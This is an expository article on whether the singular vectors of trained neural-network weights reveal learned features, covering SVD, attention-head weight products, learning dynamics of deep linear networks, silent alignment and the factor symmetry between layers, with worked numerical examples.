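# Can singular vectors of trained weights be trusted to show what a neural network has learned?

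## What would it mean for singular vectors to reveal learned features?

A neural network is a function built from many simple steps, most of which multiply a list of numbers by a matrix. The entries of those matrices are the network's weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights, and none is labeled with what it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation the weights carry out.

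One proposal in that field is to apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the trained weights. SVD splits any matrix into pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Proponents hope that these pieces correspond to things the network has learned. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) report promising cases in CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. One piece matches phrases about the colour red, and another matches phrases about winter.

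### Layers, features and training

Each layer receives its input as a vector $x$, a list of numbers called activations. The layer multiplies $x$ by its weight matrix to get $y = Wx$, and often applies a nonlinear function to each entry of $y$, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Activation space is the space of all activation vectors, and in language models it has from a few hundred to tens of thousands of dimensions.

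A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space, and uses in its computation. If redness has direction $a$ and roundness direction $b$, the activations for a red ball might be $2a + 1.5b$ plus contributions from everything else in the picture. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks generally work this way, with concepts combining by vector addition and the length of each vector giving the concept's intensity. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, and cite counterexamples to the strong version, that all of them are. They also acknowledge that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention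 Heads Align with Features*, require a feature's representation to be consistent in its geometry and meaning and to have a functional role in the model. The functional role matters because an observer may be able to decode redness from a direction that the network never uses, and such a direction is not a feature.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$, where training follows a smooth curve that is easier to analyse. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if gradient updates keep restoring its size. Adam, a common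 optimizer for large models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the average gradient by the root of the average square, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones.

### Why read the weights at all?

Researchers usually look for features in a network's activations. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen concept from the activations, but Franco and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. This method doesn't require researchers to choose concepts in advance.

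Sharkey and colleagues describe several drawbacks of these dictionaries. The dictionary for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions became only as good as those of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The entries also depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one.

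Weights stay the same whatever the input, so reading them directly would remove the need to choose data. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), describe the larger ambition as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. The method of Gentile and colleagues needs no images or further training. They decompose every attention head in the last four layers of a CLIP image model into 64 pieces, then match the resulting 4,096 pieces to phrases from a fixed pool of concepts, which someone still has to choose. An SVD takes one call to a standard software library, while Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), learn their decomposition from activations and trained it on two billion tokens, or word fragments, for each weight matrix they studied.

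### The decomposition and its blind spots

For a matrix $W$ of rank $r$, the SVD is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0.$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors in the input space, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors in the output space. Each term of the sum is called a singular mode. It measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_i$, which is the mode's strength, and outputs the result along $u_i$. Researchers call $v_i$ the direction a layer reads from and $u_i$ the direction it writes to. Papers that put the activations to the left of the matrix, such as the one by Gentile and colleagues, swap "left" and "right".

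The modes come from the Gram matrices of $W$, its products with its own transpose. The eigenvectors of $W^\top W$ are the right singular vectors, the eigenvectors of $WW^\top$ are the left ones, and the nonzero eigenvalues of both are the squared singular values. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Gram matrix has eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the singular values are $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. The right singular vectors are $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Multiplying each by $W$ and rescaling to unit length gives $u_1 = (1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $u_2 = (3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$. Written out, the two modes add up to the original matrix:

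$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now suppose that the network has two features at this layer, and that they lie along the coordinate axes of the input. The matrix sends the first axis to $(3,4)$ and the second to $(0,5)$. Both outputs have length 5, so $W$ is also a sum of two equally strong rank-one pieces, one per feature. The SVD contains neither piece. Its modes respond to the sum and the difference of the two features, and one mode is three times as strong as the other. Both decompositions reproduce the four entries of $W$ exactly, so the entries give no reason to prefer either. Cao and colleagues make the general point that a weight matrix has many decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which components the model uses.

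The SVD does not recover the features in this example because their output directions, $(3,4)$ and $(0,5)$, are far from perpendicular, and singular vectors are always perpendicular. Several features can therefore match several singular vectors only if the features are nearly orthogonal. Franco and colleagues count this near-orthogonality as a second surprise, in addition to any singular vector matching any feature at all. A matrix also cannot have more modes than dimensions, whereas a network may store more features than that by letting their directions overlap (superposition).

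Equal singular values cause a different problem, because they leave the vectors undetermined. The identity matrix satisfies $I = \sum_i q_i q_i^\top$ for every orthonormal basis $q_1, \dots, q_n$, so every such basis is a valid singular basis, and a computer's choice among them is an accident of its algorithm. When $k$ modes of any matrix share a singular value, only the $k$-dimensional subspaces that they span on each side are fixed. Near-ties are almost as bad. Compare

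$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two matrices can differ by at most 0.01 in every entry and have the same singular values, 1.01 and 0.99, while the singular vectors of one are the coordinate axes and those of the other are the diagonals, 45 degrees away. How far a disturbance can turn the singular vectors depends on its size relative to the gap between neighbouring singular values. Where the gaps are small, a little noise from training can turn the vectors a long way, so an interpretation of any single vector is worth little, though the subspace these vectors span may still be meaningful.

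### What people decompose in a transformer

Much of this work concerns transformers, the standard design for language models, and especially their attention heads. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. An attention head moves information from one token's vector to another's. They showed that choosing which tokens to take information from is separable from determining what information to take and how to add it at the destination.

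The query-key product governs where the information comes from. If $r$ is the vector at the receiving token and $s$ the vector at a possible source, the head computes a score

$$\ell = r^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, s = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i^\top r)(v_i^\top s),$$

and then converts the scores for all possible sources into positive proportions that sum to one. The sum on the right is the SVD of $W_Q^\top W_K$ at work. Each mode pairs a direction at the receiving token with a direction at the source and raises the score when both are present with the same sign. One can imagine a mode that pairs "pronoun" with "name", so that pronouns attend to the names they might refer to.

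The output-value product $W_O W_V$ determines what content the head moves between tokens. The head multiplies each source vector by this matrix and adds the results at the receiving token, in proportions set by the attention scores. Each singular mode of the product pairs a direction the head reads from the source with a direction it writes to the receiving token. Gentile and colleagues give the example of an image model, where such a product might read redness from a patch that shows an apple and write it into the vector that summarises the whole image.

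Analysts decompose the products because the separate factors are partly arbitrary. One can multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse without changing what the head computes. Each product has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but its rank is at most the internal size of the head, often 64 or 128. The coordinates of the residual stream are also arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the stream and every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour. Singular vectors would rotate with the features and keep their relation to them, while individual coordinates would not. A transformer's feed-forward layers have a nonlinear function between their two matrices, so analysts have to decompose each matrix separately.

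### Three claims in one

"Singular vectors reveal learned features" can mean that the singular vectors point along feature directions, that the singular values rank the features by importance, or that the network causally uses those directions to produce its output. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

To test whether singular vectors point in the same directions as learned features, a researcher must know the feature directions from another source and measure their cosine similarity with the singular vectors, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. The right singular vectors in the worked example above fail this test because each has a similarity of about 0.71 with both features.

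How much a mode contributes to the output depends on the data as well as on its singular value. For an input $x$, a mode contributes $\sigma_i (v_i^\top x)\, u_i$, so its average squared contribution is $\sigma_i^2\, v_i^\top C v_i$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the data. If activations along $v_i$ rarely exceed 0.01, a mode with singular value 10 rarely adds more than 0.1. A mode with singular value 1 and a typical activation of 5 adds fifty times as much. The belief that singular values rank importance draws on the theorem that the $k$ largest modes together form the closest rank-$k$ approximation to $W$, as measured by the sum of squared errors over the entries. That measure weights all input directions equally, however often they occur in the data. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the effect of a head's singular vector depends on the inputs and the attention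 scores as well as the weights.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested whether larger singular values matter more. In Pythia, a small open language model, they set one tenth of the singular values to zero at a time, in all matrices of a given type, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Deleting the largest tenth always did serious damage. In the feed-forward matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth hurt more than deleting tenths from the middle of the range, so size is a fair guide to importance only at the top of the range. Staats and colleagues suggest this happens because no singular value starts out near zero in a matrix that is not square, so training can also store information by shrinking a direction relative to the rest.

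Causal use is the hardest of the three to establish, because a large weight may do nothing. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic, compares the size of a one-layer transformer's direct connections between tokens with their effect on its predictions. The largest connection from the token "IN" raises the probability of "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Its effect on the predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from "IN", and it makes the predictions worse. The connection exists because thousands of tokens share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. These connections are not singular modes, but a mode can also be large without the network using it. To show use, a researcher has to change the mode and measure the effect on the output. Deleting any large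 part of a matrix will disturb the model, so the effect of deleting a mode should be compared with that of deleting an equally large part along other directions.

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, even a matrix of random numbers, so the existence of the decomposition does not establish any of the three claims. If a large $m \times n$ matrix has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, its singular values fill a band from $s\,|\sqrt n - \sqrt m|$ to $s(\sqrt n + \sqrt m)$, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes their density. The modes of such a matrix can still be ranked by strength, but the ranking is due to chance.

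Singular values outside the band show that training has changed something. Staats and colleagues found many of them in the query matrices of three language models, and few in the attention-output matrices. In one feed-forward matrix of Bert, the singular vectors for these values had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with one of the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary independently. The best match expected by chance in 768 dimensions is little more than 0.1, so training had moved those vectors towards something in the data. But a direction of high variance can still be a mixture of several features. Calling it a feature requires either a test on the model or a theory of why gradient descent would put a feature there. Such a theory is easiest to work out for networks without the nonlinear function, where every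 layer is only a matrix.

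## Why do linear networks learn the singular modes of their data?

A linear network with two weight matrices computes $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but using two changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the current value of the other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the resulting equations for one class of starting weights. In that solution, the network learns the singular modes of a matrix computed from the data, roughly one at a time and strongest first.

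### From gradient descent to one equation per mode

Let the training examples be pairs $(x, y)$ and the loss half the squared error, $L = \tfrac12 \sum \lVert y - W_2 W_1 x \rVert^2$. The gradient depends on the data only through two matrices, the input correlation matrix $\Sigma_x = \sum x x^\top$ and the input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma_{yx} = \sum y x^\top$. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma_x), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma_{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma_x)\,W_1^\top.$$

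The bracket is the part of the correlation between inputs and targets that the network does not yet reproduce. Each matrix changes by the bracket times the other matrix, so neither changes much when both are close to zero.

Now assume whitened inputs, $\Sigma_x = I$. The loss is then lowest when $W_2 W_1 = \Sigma_{yx}$, which the network can reach if its hidden layer has at least as many units as $\Sigma_{yx}$ has modes. (With only $k$ hidden units, the one stable end point keeps the $k$ strongest modes.) Write the SVD of the data matrix as $\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$, and describe the weights by what they do to these directions. Let $a_i = W_1 v_i$ be the hidden activity that the input direction $v_i$ produces, and $b_i = W_2^\top u_i$ the hidden direction that feeds the output direction $u_i$. In these terms the first equation becomes

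$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = (s_i - a_i \cdot b_i)\, b_i \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} (a_i \cdot b_j)\, b_j,$$

and the second is the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The number $a_i \cdot b_i$ measures how strongly the network connects $v_i$ to $u_i$. The first term makes $a_i$ and $b_i$ grow towards each other until that number reaches $s_i$. The sum pushes apart the vectors of different modes, until $v_i$ has no effect on any output direction but its own.

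The sum couples all the modes, which makes the equations hard to solve. Saxe and his co-authors removed it by choosing a special start, in which $a_i = a\,r_i$ and $b_i = b\,r_i$. Here the $r_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the hidden space, and $a$ and $b$ are plain numbers, different for each mode. Every product $a_i \cdot b_j$ between different modes is then zero and stays zero, and each mode follows its own pair of equations:

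$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

These keep $a^2 - b^2$ constant, which is a simple case of a conservation law that the next section takes up. If $a = b$ at the start, the two stay equal. The strength of the mode in the network is $u = ab$, a number that should not be confused with the singular vector $u_i$, and it obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u) = 2u\,(s - u).$$

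This is the logistic equation, familiar from population growth. The factor $u$ makes growth slow near zero, and the factor $s - u$ makes it slow again near the target. Starting from $u_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve,

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/u_0}, \qquad t_{\text{half}} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right),$$

where $t_{\text{half}}$ is the time at which the mode reaches half its final strength. Since $u_0$ appears only inside a logarithm, the waiting time is close to inversely proportional to $s$.

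### Two modes, one after the other

If a dataset has two modes, $s = 3$ and $s = 1$, and both start from $u_0 = 0.0001$, the strong mode reaches half strength at $t = \ln(29{,}999)/6 \approx 1.72$ and the weak one at $t = \ln(9{,}999)/2 \approx 4.61$.

| Time | Strength of the mode with $s = 3$ | Strength of the mode with $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.005 |
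| 3 | 3.00 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.99 |

At $t = 3$ the network has finished learning the strong mode and hardly begun learning the weak one, so $W_2 W_1$ is almost a rank-one matrix. The loss falls in two steps with a plateau between them.

In a network with a single weight matrix, each mode instead follows $s(1 - e^{-t})$ from a zero start, so both modes reach half strength at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The network still ends with the same matrix, $\Sigma_{yx}$, and therefore with the same singular vectors. Any method that minimises the squared error on whitened data reaches this matrix, so finding the data's modes in the trained map does not depend on depth or on gradient descent. The two-layer dynamics determine the order in which the modes are learned and the form of the individual layers. At the end of training, the right singular vectors of $W_1$ are the $v_i$,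 the left singular vectors of $W_2$ are the $u_i$, and each layer carries a mode with strength $\sqrt{s_i}$. On the hidden side, both layers use the directions $r_i$, which come from the starting weights and carry no information about the data.

### Canaries, salmon, oaks and roses

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the same theory to model how children acquire concepts. The network learns to predict a living thing's properties from its identity. One toy dataset has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals can move, and each item has a property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The SVD of this dataset gives one mode shared by all four items and three that separate animals from plants, birds from fish, and flowers from trees.

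The arithmetic is easy to check if the table also records that all four items grow and that the two plants have roots. Each item's input vector has a single 1 in it, so $\Sigma_x = I$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$ is just the table of properties. Its modes are:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$ |
| Animal–plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ |
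| Bird–fish | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower–tree | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

The network learns the broad distinction before the fine ones. With only the top two modes, it does not yet distinguish the canary from the salmon, so it mistakenly gives both a score of 0.5 for "can fly". The bird–fish mode then adds 0.5 for the canary and subtracts 0.5 for the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to false beliefs that children hold temporarily, such as that worms have bones. A single-layer network starting from zero avoids this error because its "can fly" score for the salmon stays at zero throughout training.

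The bottom two modes have equal singular values, so a computer could also return a mode that contrasts the canary and rose with the salmon and oak, a split that matches no recognizable category.

### What the derivation needs

Of all the assumptions, whitening affects the singular vectors most directly. Without it the best linear map is $\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_x^{-1}$, whose singular vectors generally differ from those of $\Sigma_{yx}$. Suppose the correct map is $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ and the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Then

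$$\Sigma_{yx} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its leading right singular vector lies about 30 degrees from the first axis. A network with small weights begins by growing along that tilted direction, since the term with $\Sigma_x$ is negligible at first. It has to finish on the axis, so the singular vector turns while the loss is falling.

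Saxe and colleagues showed that the modes still separate if the inputs vary along the same axes $v_i$ that the task uses, with any variance $d_i$ along each. They found that this condition roughly holds for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The equation for a mode becomes $du/dt = 2u(s - d\,u)$. The early growth rate still depends on $s$, but the final strength is $s/d$. A mode with $s = 3$ and $d = 10$ appears early and ends at 0.3, while one with $s = 1$ and $d = 0.5$ appears late and ends at 2. In this example, the network learns the mode with the larger final singular value second.

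The squared loss matters because it makes the gradient depend on the dataset only through two correlation matrices. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the error on each example is a nonlinear function of the network's output, so no fixed matrix describes how the data affects the gradient throughout training.

The layers of a linear network multiply into one matrix with one SVD because there is no nonlinearity between them. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with a tanh nonlinearity on hierarchical data and found that its modes rose along curves similar to the linear network's, but slightly later. They warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem. A tanh unit is nearly linear for small inputs, so the theory may describe such a network early in training and fail later.

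### How small random weights line up

The special start looks like cheating, because one needs the SVD of the data to construct it. In simulations, though, networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves closely. The equations show why. While the weights are small, products of three weights are negligible, which leaves

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = s_i\, b_i, \qquad \frac{db_i}{dt} = s_i\, a_i.$$

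The sum $a_i + b_i$ grows as $e^{s_i t}$ and the difference $a_i - b_i$ shrinks as $e^{-s_i t}$, so two vectors that start out random become nearly equal, as the derivation requires. Strong modes also grow faster than weak ones. For modes with $s = 3$ and $s = 1$, the strong mode's contribution to $W_2 W_1$ has grown about 400-fold by $t = 1$ and the weak one's about sevenfold, so the leading singular vectors of the product turn towards $u_1$ and $v_1$. The vectors of different modes may still overlap in the hidden space, but once the strong mode is large, competition between modes removes the overlap.

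The loss barely changes during this, because 400 times 0.0001 is 0.04 and the target is 3. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named the effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. For a two-layer linear network with a single output and starting weights of scale $\sigma$, they found that alignment takes about $1/s$, while the loss starts to fall at about $\ln(s/\sigma^2)/s$. Smaller starting weights therefore delay the fall in the loss but not the alignment.

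Atanasov and colleagues tracked alignment through the tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. In a two-layer linear network, the kernel contains the Gram matrix $W_1^\top W_1$, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of the input layer. They also trained a two-layer network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel had aligned with the task by about $t = 50$, and the loss began to move at about $t = 300$. This early alignment was weaker on inputs that were not whitened, because the kernel's eigenvectors kept turning while the loss fell, as in the example with correlated inputs above. In networks with more layers, shrinking the starting weights delays both alignment and the fall in loss, so it no longer guarantees that alignment finishes well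 before the loss falls, although alignment still came first in their simulations.

A dataset with a single output has only one mode to align with. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed the harder case in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow together and the data have a number of modes proportional to them. They assumed whitened inputs and started one layer at zero and the other at a random matrix with perpendicular columns, each of squared length $2\rho$. In the limit of small $\rho$, the singular subspaces of $W_2 W_1$ approach those of the data within a time that does not depend on $\rho$, while the singular values and the loss stay where they began. Visible learning comes later, at times proportional to $\ln(1/\rho)$. At time $t$ in this phase, the network has learned the modes stronger than

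$$\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{2t}$$

and has nearly nothing of the rest. The threshold sweeps down through the spectrum, and the remaining error consists entirely of modes it has not yet reached. In a small network the loss falls in steps, one per mode, and in the high-dimensional limit the steps merge into a smooth decline.

How well the vectors align depends on the gaps between singular values. Martin and colleagues proved that the error in the subspace of the top $k$ modes shrinks exponentially in time when there is a fixed gap below the $k$-th singular value. Without such a gap, they could guarantee only that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Near-ties between singular values are a reason to distrust individual singular vectors of a finished matrix, and they also slow the vectors' alignment during training.

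### Large starting weights

If training instead starts with $a = 100$ and $b = 0$, for a mode that needs $ab = 3$, it ends with $b \approx 0.03$ and $a \approx 100.000005$, because $a^2 - b^2$ stays at 10,000. The network fits the mode while barely changing its weights. The weight $b$ approaches its final value at the rate $a^2 = 10{,}000$ whatever the value of $s$, so the network learns strong and weak modes at the same time instead of in stages.

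In lazy training, a network's weights change so little, relative to their size, that its tangent kernel stays nearly fixed. In the opposite regime, called rich or feature-learning, the kernel and the hidden representation adapt to the data. The scale of the starting weights and the width of the network help determine which regime a network is in.

Under lazy training, the singular vectors of individual layers are less reliable than those of the product. Suppose $W_1$ starts as a large random matrix, with at least as many hidden units as inputs, and $W_2$ starts at zero. $W_1$ hardly changes, so after training its singular vectors are still those of a random matrix. $W_2$ must both undo the random mixing in $W_1$ and fit the task, so its singular vectors reflect both. The product $W_2 W_1$ still ends at $\Sigma_{yx}$, because that is the only map that minimizes the loss on whitened inputs.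 Decomposing the product therefore recovers the data's modes in either regime, but decomposing a single layer does so reliably only if the initial weights are small.

At the exact end point that Martin and colleagues derived for their network, the squared singular value of the input layer is $\sqrt{s^2 + \rho^2} + \rho$ for a learned mode of strength $s$, and $2\rho$ for leftover directions that carry no signal. With $\rho = 0.0001$ and $s = 3$, these are 3.0001 and 0.0002, so the mode is easy to identify. With $\rho = 5{,}000$ and the same $s$, they are 10,000.0009 and 10,000. In theory the learned mode is still a singular vector of the layer, but the gap is so small that a tiny disturbance would rotate it. An ordinary random start spreads the singular values much further apart than 0.0009, so the singular vectors of the starting weights would dominate.

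### Noise from small batches

Real training computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, a method known as stochastic gradient descent. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, asked whether the resulting noise destroys the stages. They modelled the noise as a random push whose size depends on the current weights. If the modes are aligned and the layers balanced, each mode again gets its own equation. For two layers, and targets without noise of their own, the variance of the push along a mode of current strength $u$ is proportional to

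$$\frac{\eta}{B}\; u^2 (s - u)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ the number of examples in a batch. The noise vanishes when the network has none of the mode and again when it has all of it, and it peaks at $u = s/2$. With four layers the peak comes at $0.6s$. A burst of noise along a direction is therefore a sign that the network is in the middle of learning it.

They trained networks of two and four layers, with 12 units per layer, to imitate a matrix with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, using one example per step. The modes still appeared from strongest to weakest, though more slowly than under full gradient descent. The strength of the top mode settled on its correct value when the targets were exact, but kept fluctuating around that value when noise was added. With noisy targets, singular values read from any one checkpoint would therefore have some random error.

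The singular vectors were less closely aligned with the data's modes than the equations assume. Corlouer and colleagues measured how strongly the network linked the input direction of one mode to the output direction of another. Most of these links stayed small, but a few rose sharply just as the network was learning a mode. Singular vectors computed at such a moment would be tilted away from the data's modes. The experiments used tiny networks with three well-separated modes, so they do not establish how noise acts when many singular values are close together.

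### When is a mode of the data a concept?

Under the assumptions above, the singular vectors of the product of the trained weight matrices match those of $\Sigma_{yx}$, so they reliably show what the network has learned. Because the inputs are white, the singular values rank the modes by their average effect on the output. The network uses every mode, since its output is the sum of their contributions. But $\Sigma_{yx}$ contains only correlations between inputs and outputs, so its modes are statistics of the dataset. They match properties that people would recognise only if the concepts behind the data happen to be singular modes too.

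Among the four living things, the property "is an animal" is 1 for the canary and the salmon and 0 for the plants, but no single mode has that pattern. It is the sum of the shared mode and the animal–plant mode, which differ in strength and which the network learns at different times. If "grows" and "has roots" are deleted from the table, the leading mode becomes $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$, which does detect animals, and the other three modes are equally strong. The modes change in this way even though the organisms are the same.

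Some kinds of data do guarantee a match. Saxe and colleagues generated items by letting properties pass down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations. They showed that the singular vectors then follow the branches of the tree, with larger singular values for the broader splits. They also studied separate categories hidden in noise. Let a category consist of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, in a dataset of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. If a property has probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ outside it, the network learns the category only when

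$$\frac{(p - q)^2}{q(1 - q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} > 1.$$

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26 and passes, while an equally real category of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71 and fails.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, designed a task in which concepts and modes coincide. Each input names one of five skills and supplies a string of 32 bits. For each skill, the network must say whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. They represented a skill as a function that gives the right answer, $+1$ or $-1$, when the input names that skill, and zero otherwise. These functions are orthogonal because no input names two skills. In a simple model with a product of two weights per skill, each skill follows its own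 logistic curve at a rate proportional to how often it occurs. After fitting one constant to a network trained on a single skill, Nam and colleagues could predict when each of the five would emerge in an ordinary two-layer nonlinear network. However, this prediction concerns the network's outputs. Its success does not imply that a singular vector of either weight matrix would match a skill, because each skill is a nonlinear function of many bits, which no single direction in the input space can represent.

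## If many weight settings compute the same function, which does training choose?

The data may determine the map $W_2 W_1$ that a linear network learns, but they do not determine the two matrices separately. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1),$$

so a network with layers $A W_1$ and $W_2 A^{-1}$ computes the same function as one with layers $W_1$ and $W_2$, and has the same loss. This freedom is the network's factor symmetry. Anyone who reads meaning into the singular vectors of a single layer needs to know which of these settings training reaches, and why.

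### An invertible matrix between two layers

Replacing $W_1$ with $A W_1$ makes the first layer's input-side Gram matrix $W_1^\top A^\top A\, W_1$. If $A$ is orthogonal, meaning it only rotates or reflects, then $A^\top A = I$ and the Gram matrix stays the same. The layer therefore keeps its singular values and right singular vectors, and only its left singular vectors change. If $A$ also stretches or shears, the right singular vectors and singular values generally change too.

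Suppose that the map to be learned is $\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ and that both layers equal $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. The first layer's right singular vectors are the coordinate axes, with singular values 2 and 1. A rotation and a shear give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.8 \\ 1.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix} W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

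The columns of the rotated layer are still perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, so its right singular vectors are still the axes. The sheared layer is the matrix from the first worked example of an SVD, whose right singular vectors are the diagonals. The network still computes the original map if its second layer is $\begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 0 \\ -4/15 & 1/5 \end{pmatrix}$. A stretch that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.25 and the second by 4 reverses the ranking of the modes, because the first layer's singular values along the same two axes become 0.5 and 4. Because $W_1$ is invertible here, we can turn the first layer into any invertible matrix $X$ by choosing $A = X W_1^{-1}$.

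$A$ cancels when the layers are multiplied, which is why analysts decompose an attention head's products rather than its factors. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) show in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that factor symmetry is usually the only freedom in an attention layer's weights. If the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product, then any two nearby weight settings that compute the same function have the same query-key and output-value products in every head, and their factors can differ only by invertible matrices. The function therefore determines the SVD of each product, except where singular values are tied, but not the SVD of $W_Q$ or $W_K$.

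### One function, many hidden representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every pair of weight matrices that minimizes a two-layer linear network's squared error on a dataset. They found that the function the network computes puts few constraints on its hidden activity $W_1 x$. For a task in which a network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, they chose an optimal weight setting that arranges the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. When they moved at random through the optimal settings, the output stayed the same, but a linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity soon stopped working. How well they could predict one network's hidden activity from another's depended more on the type of weight setting than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

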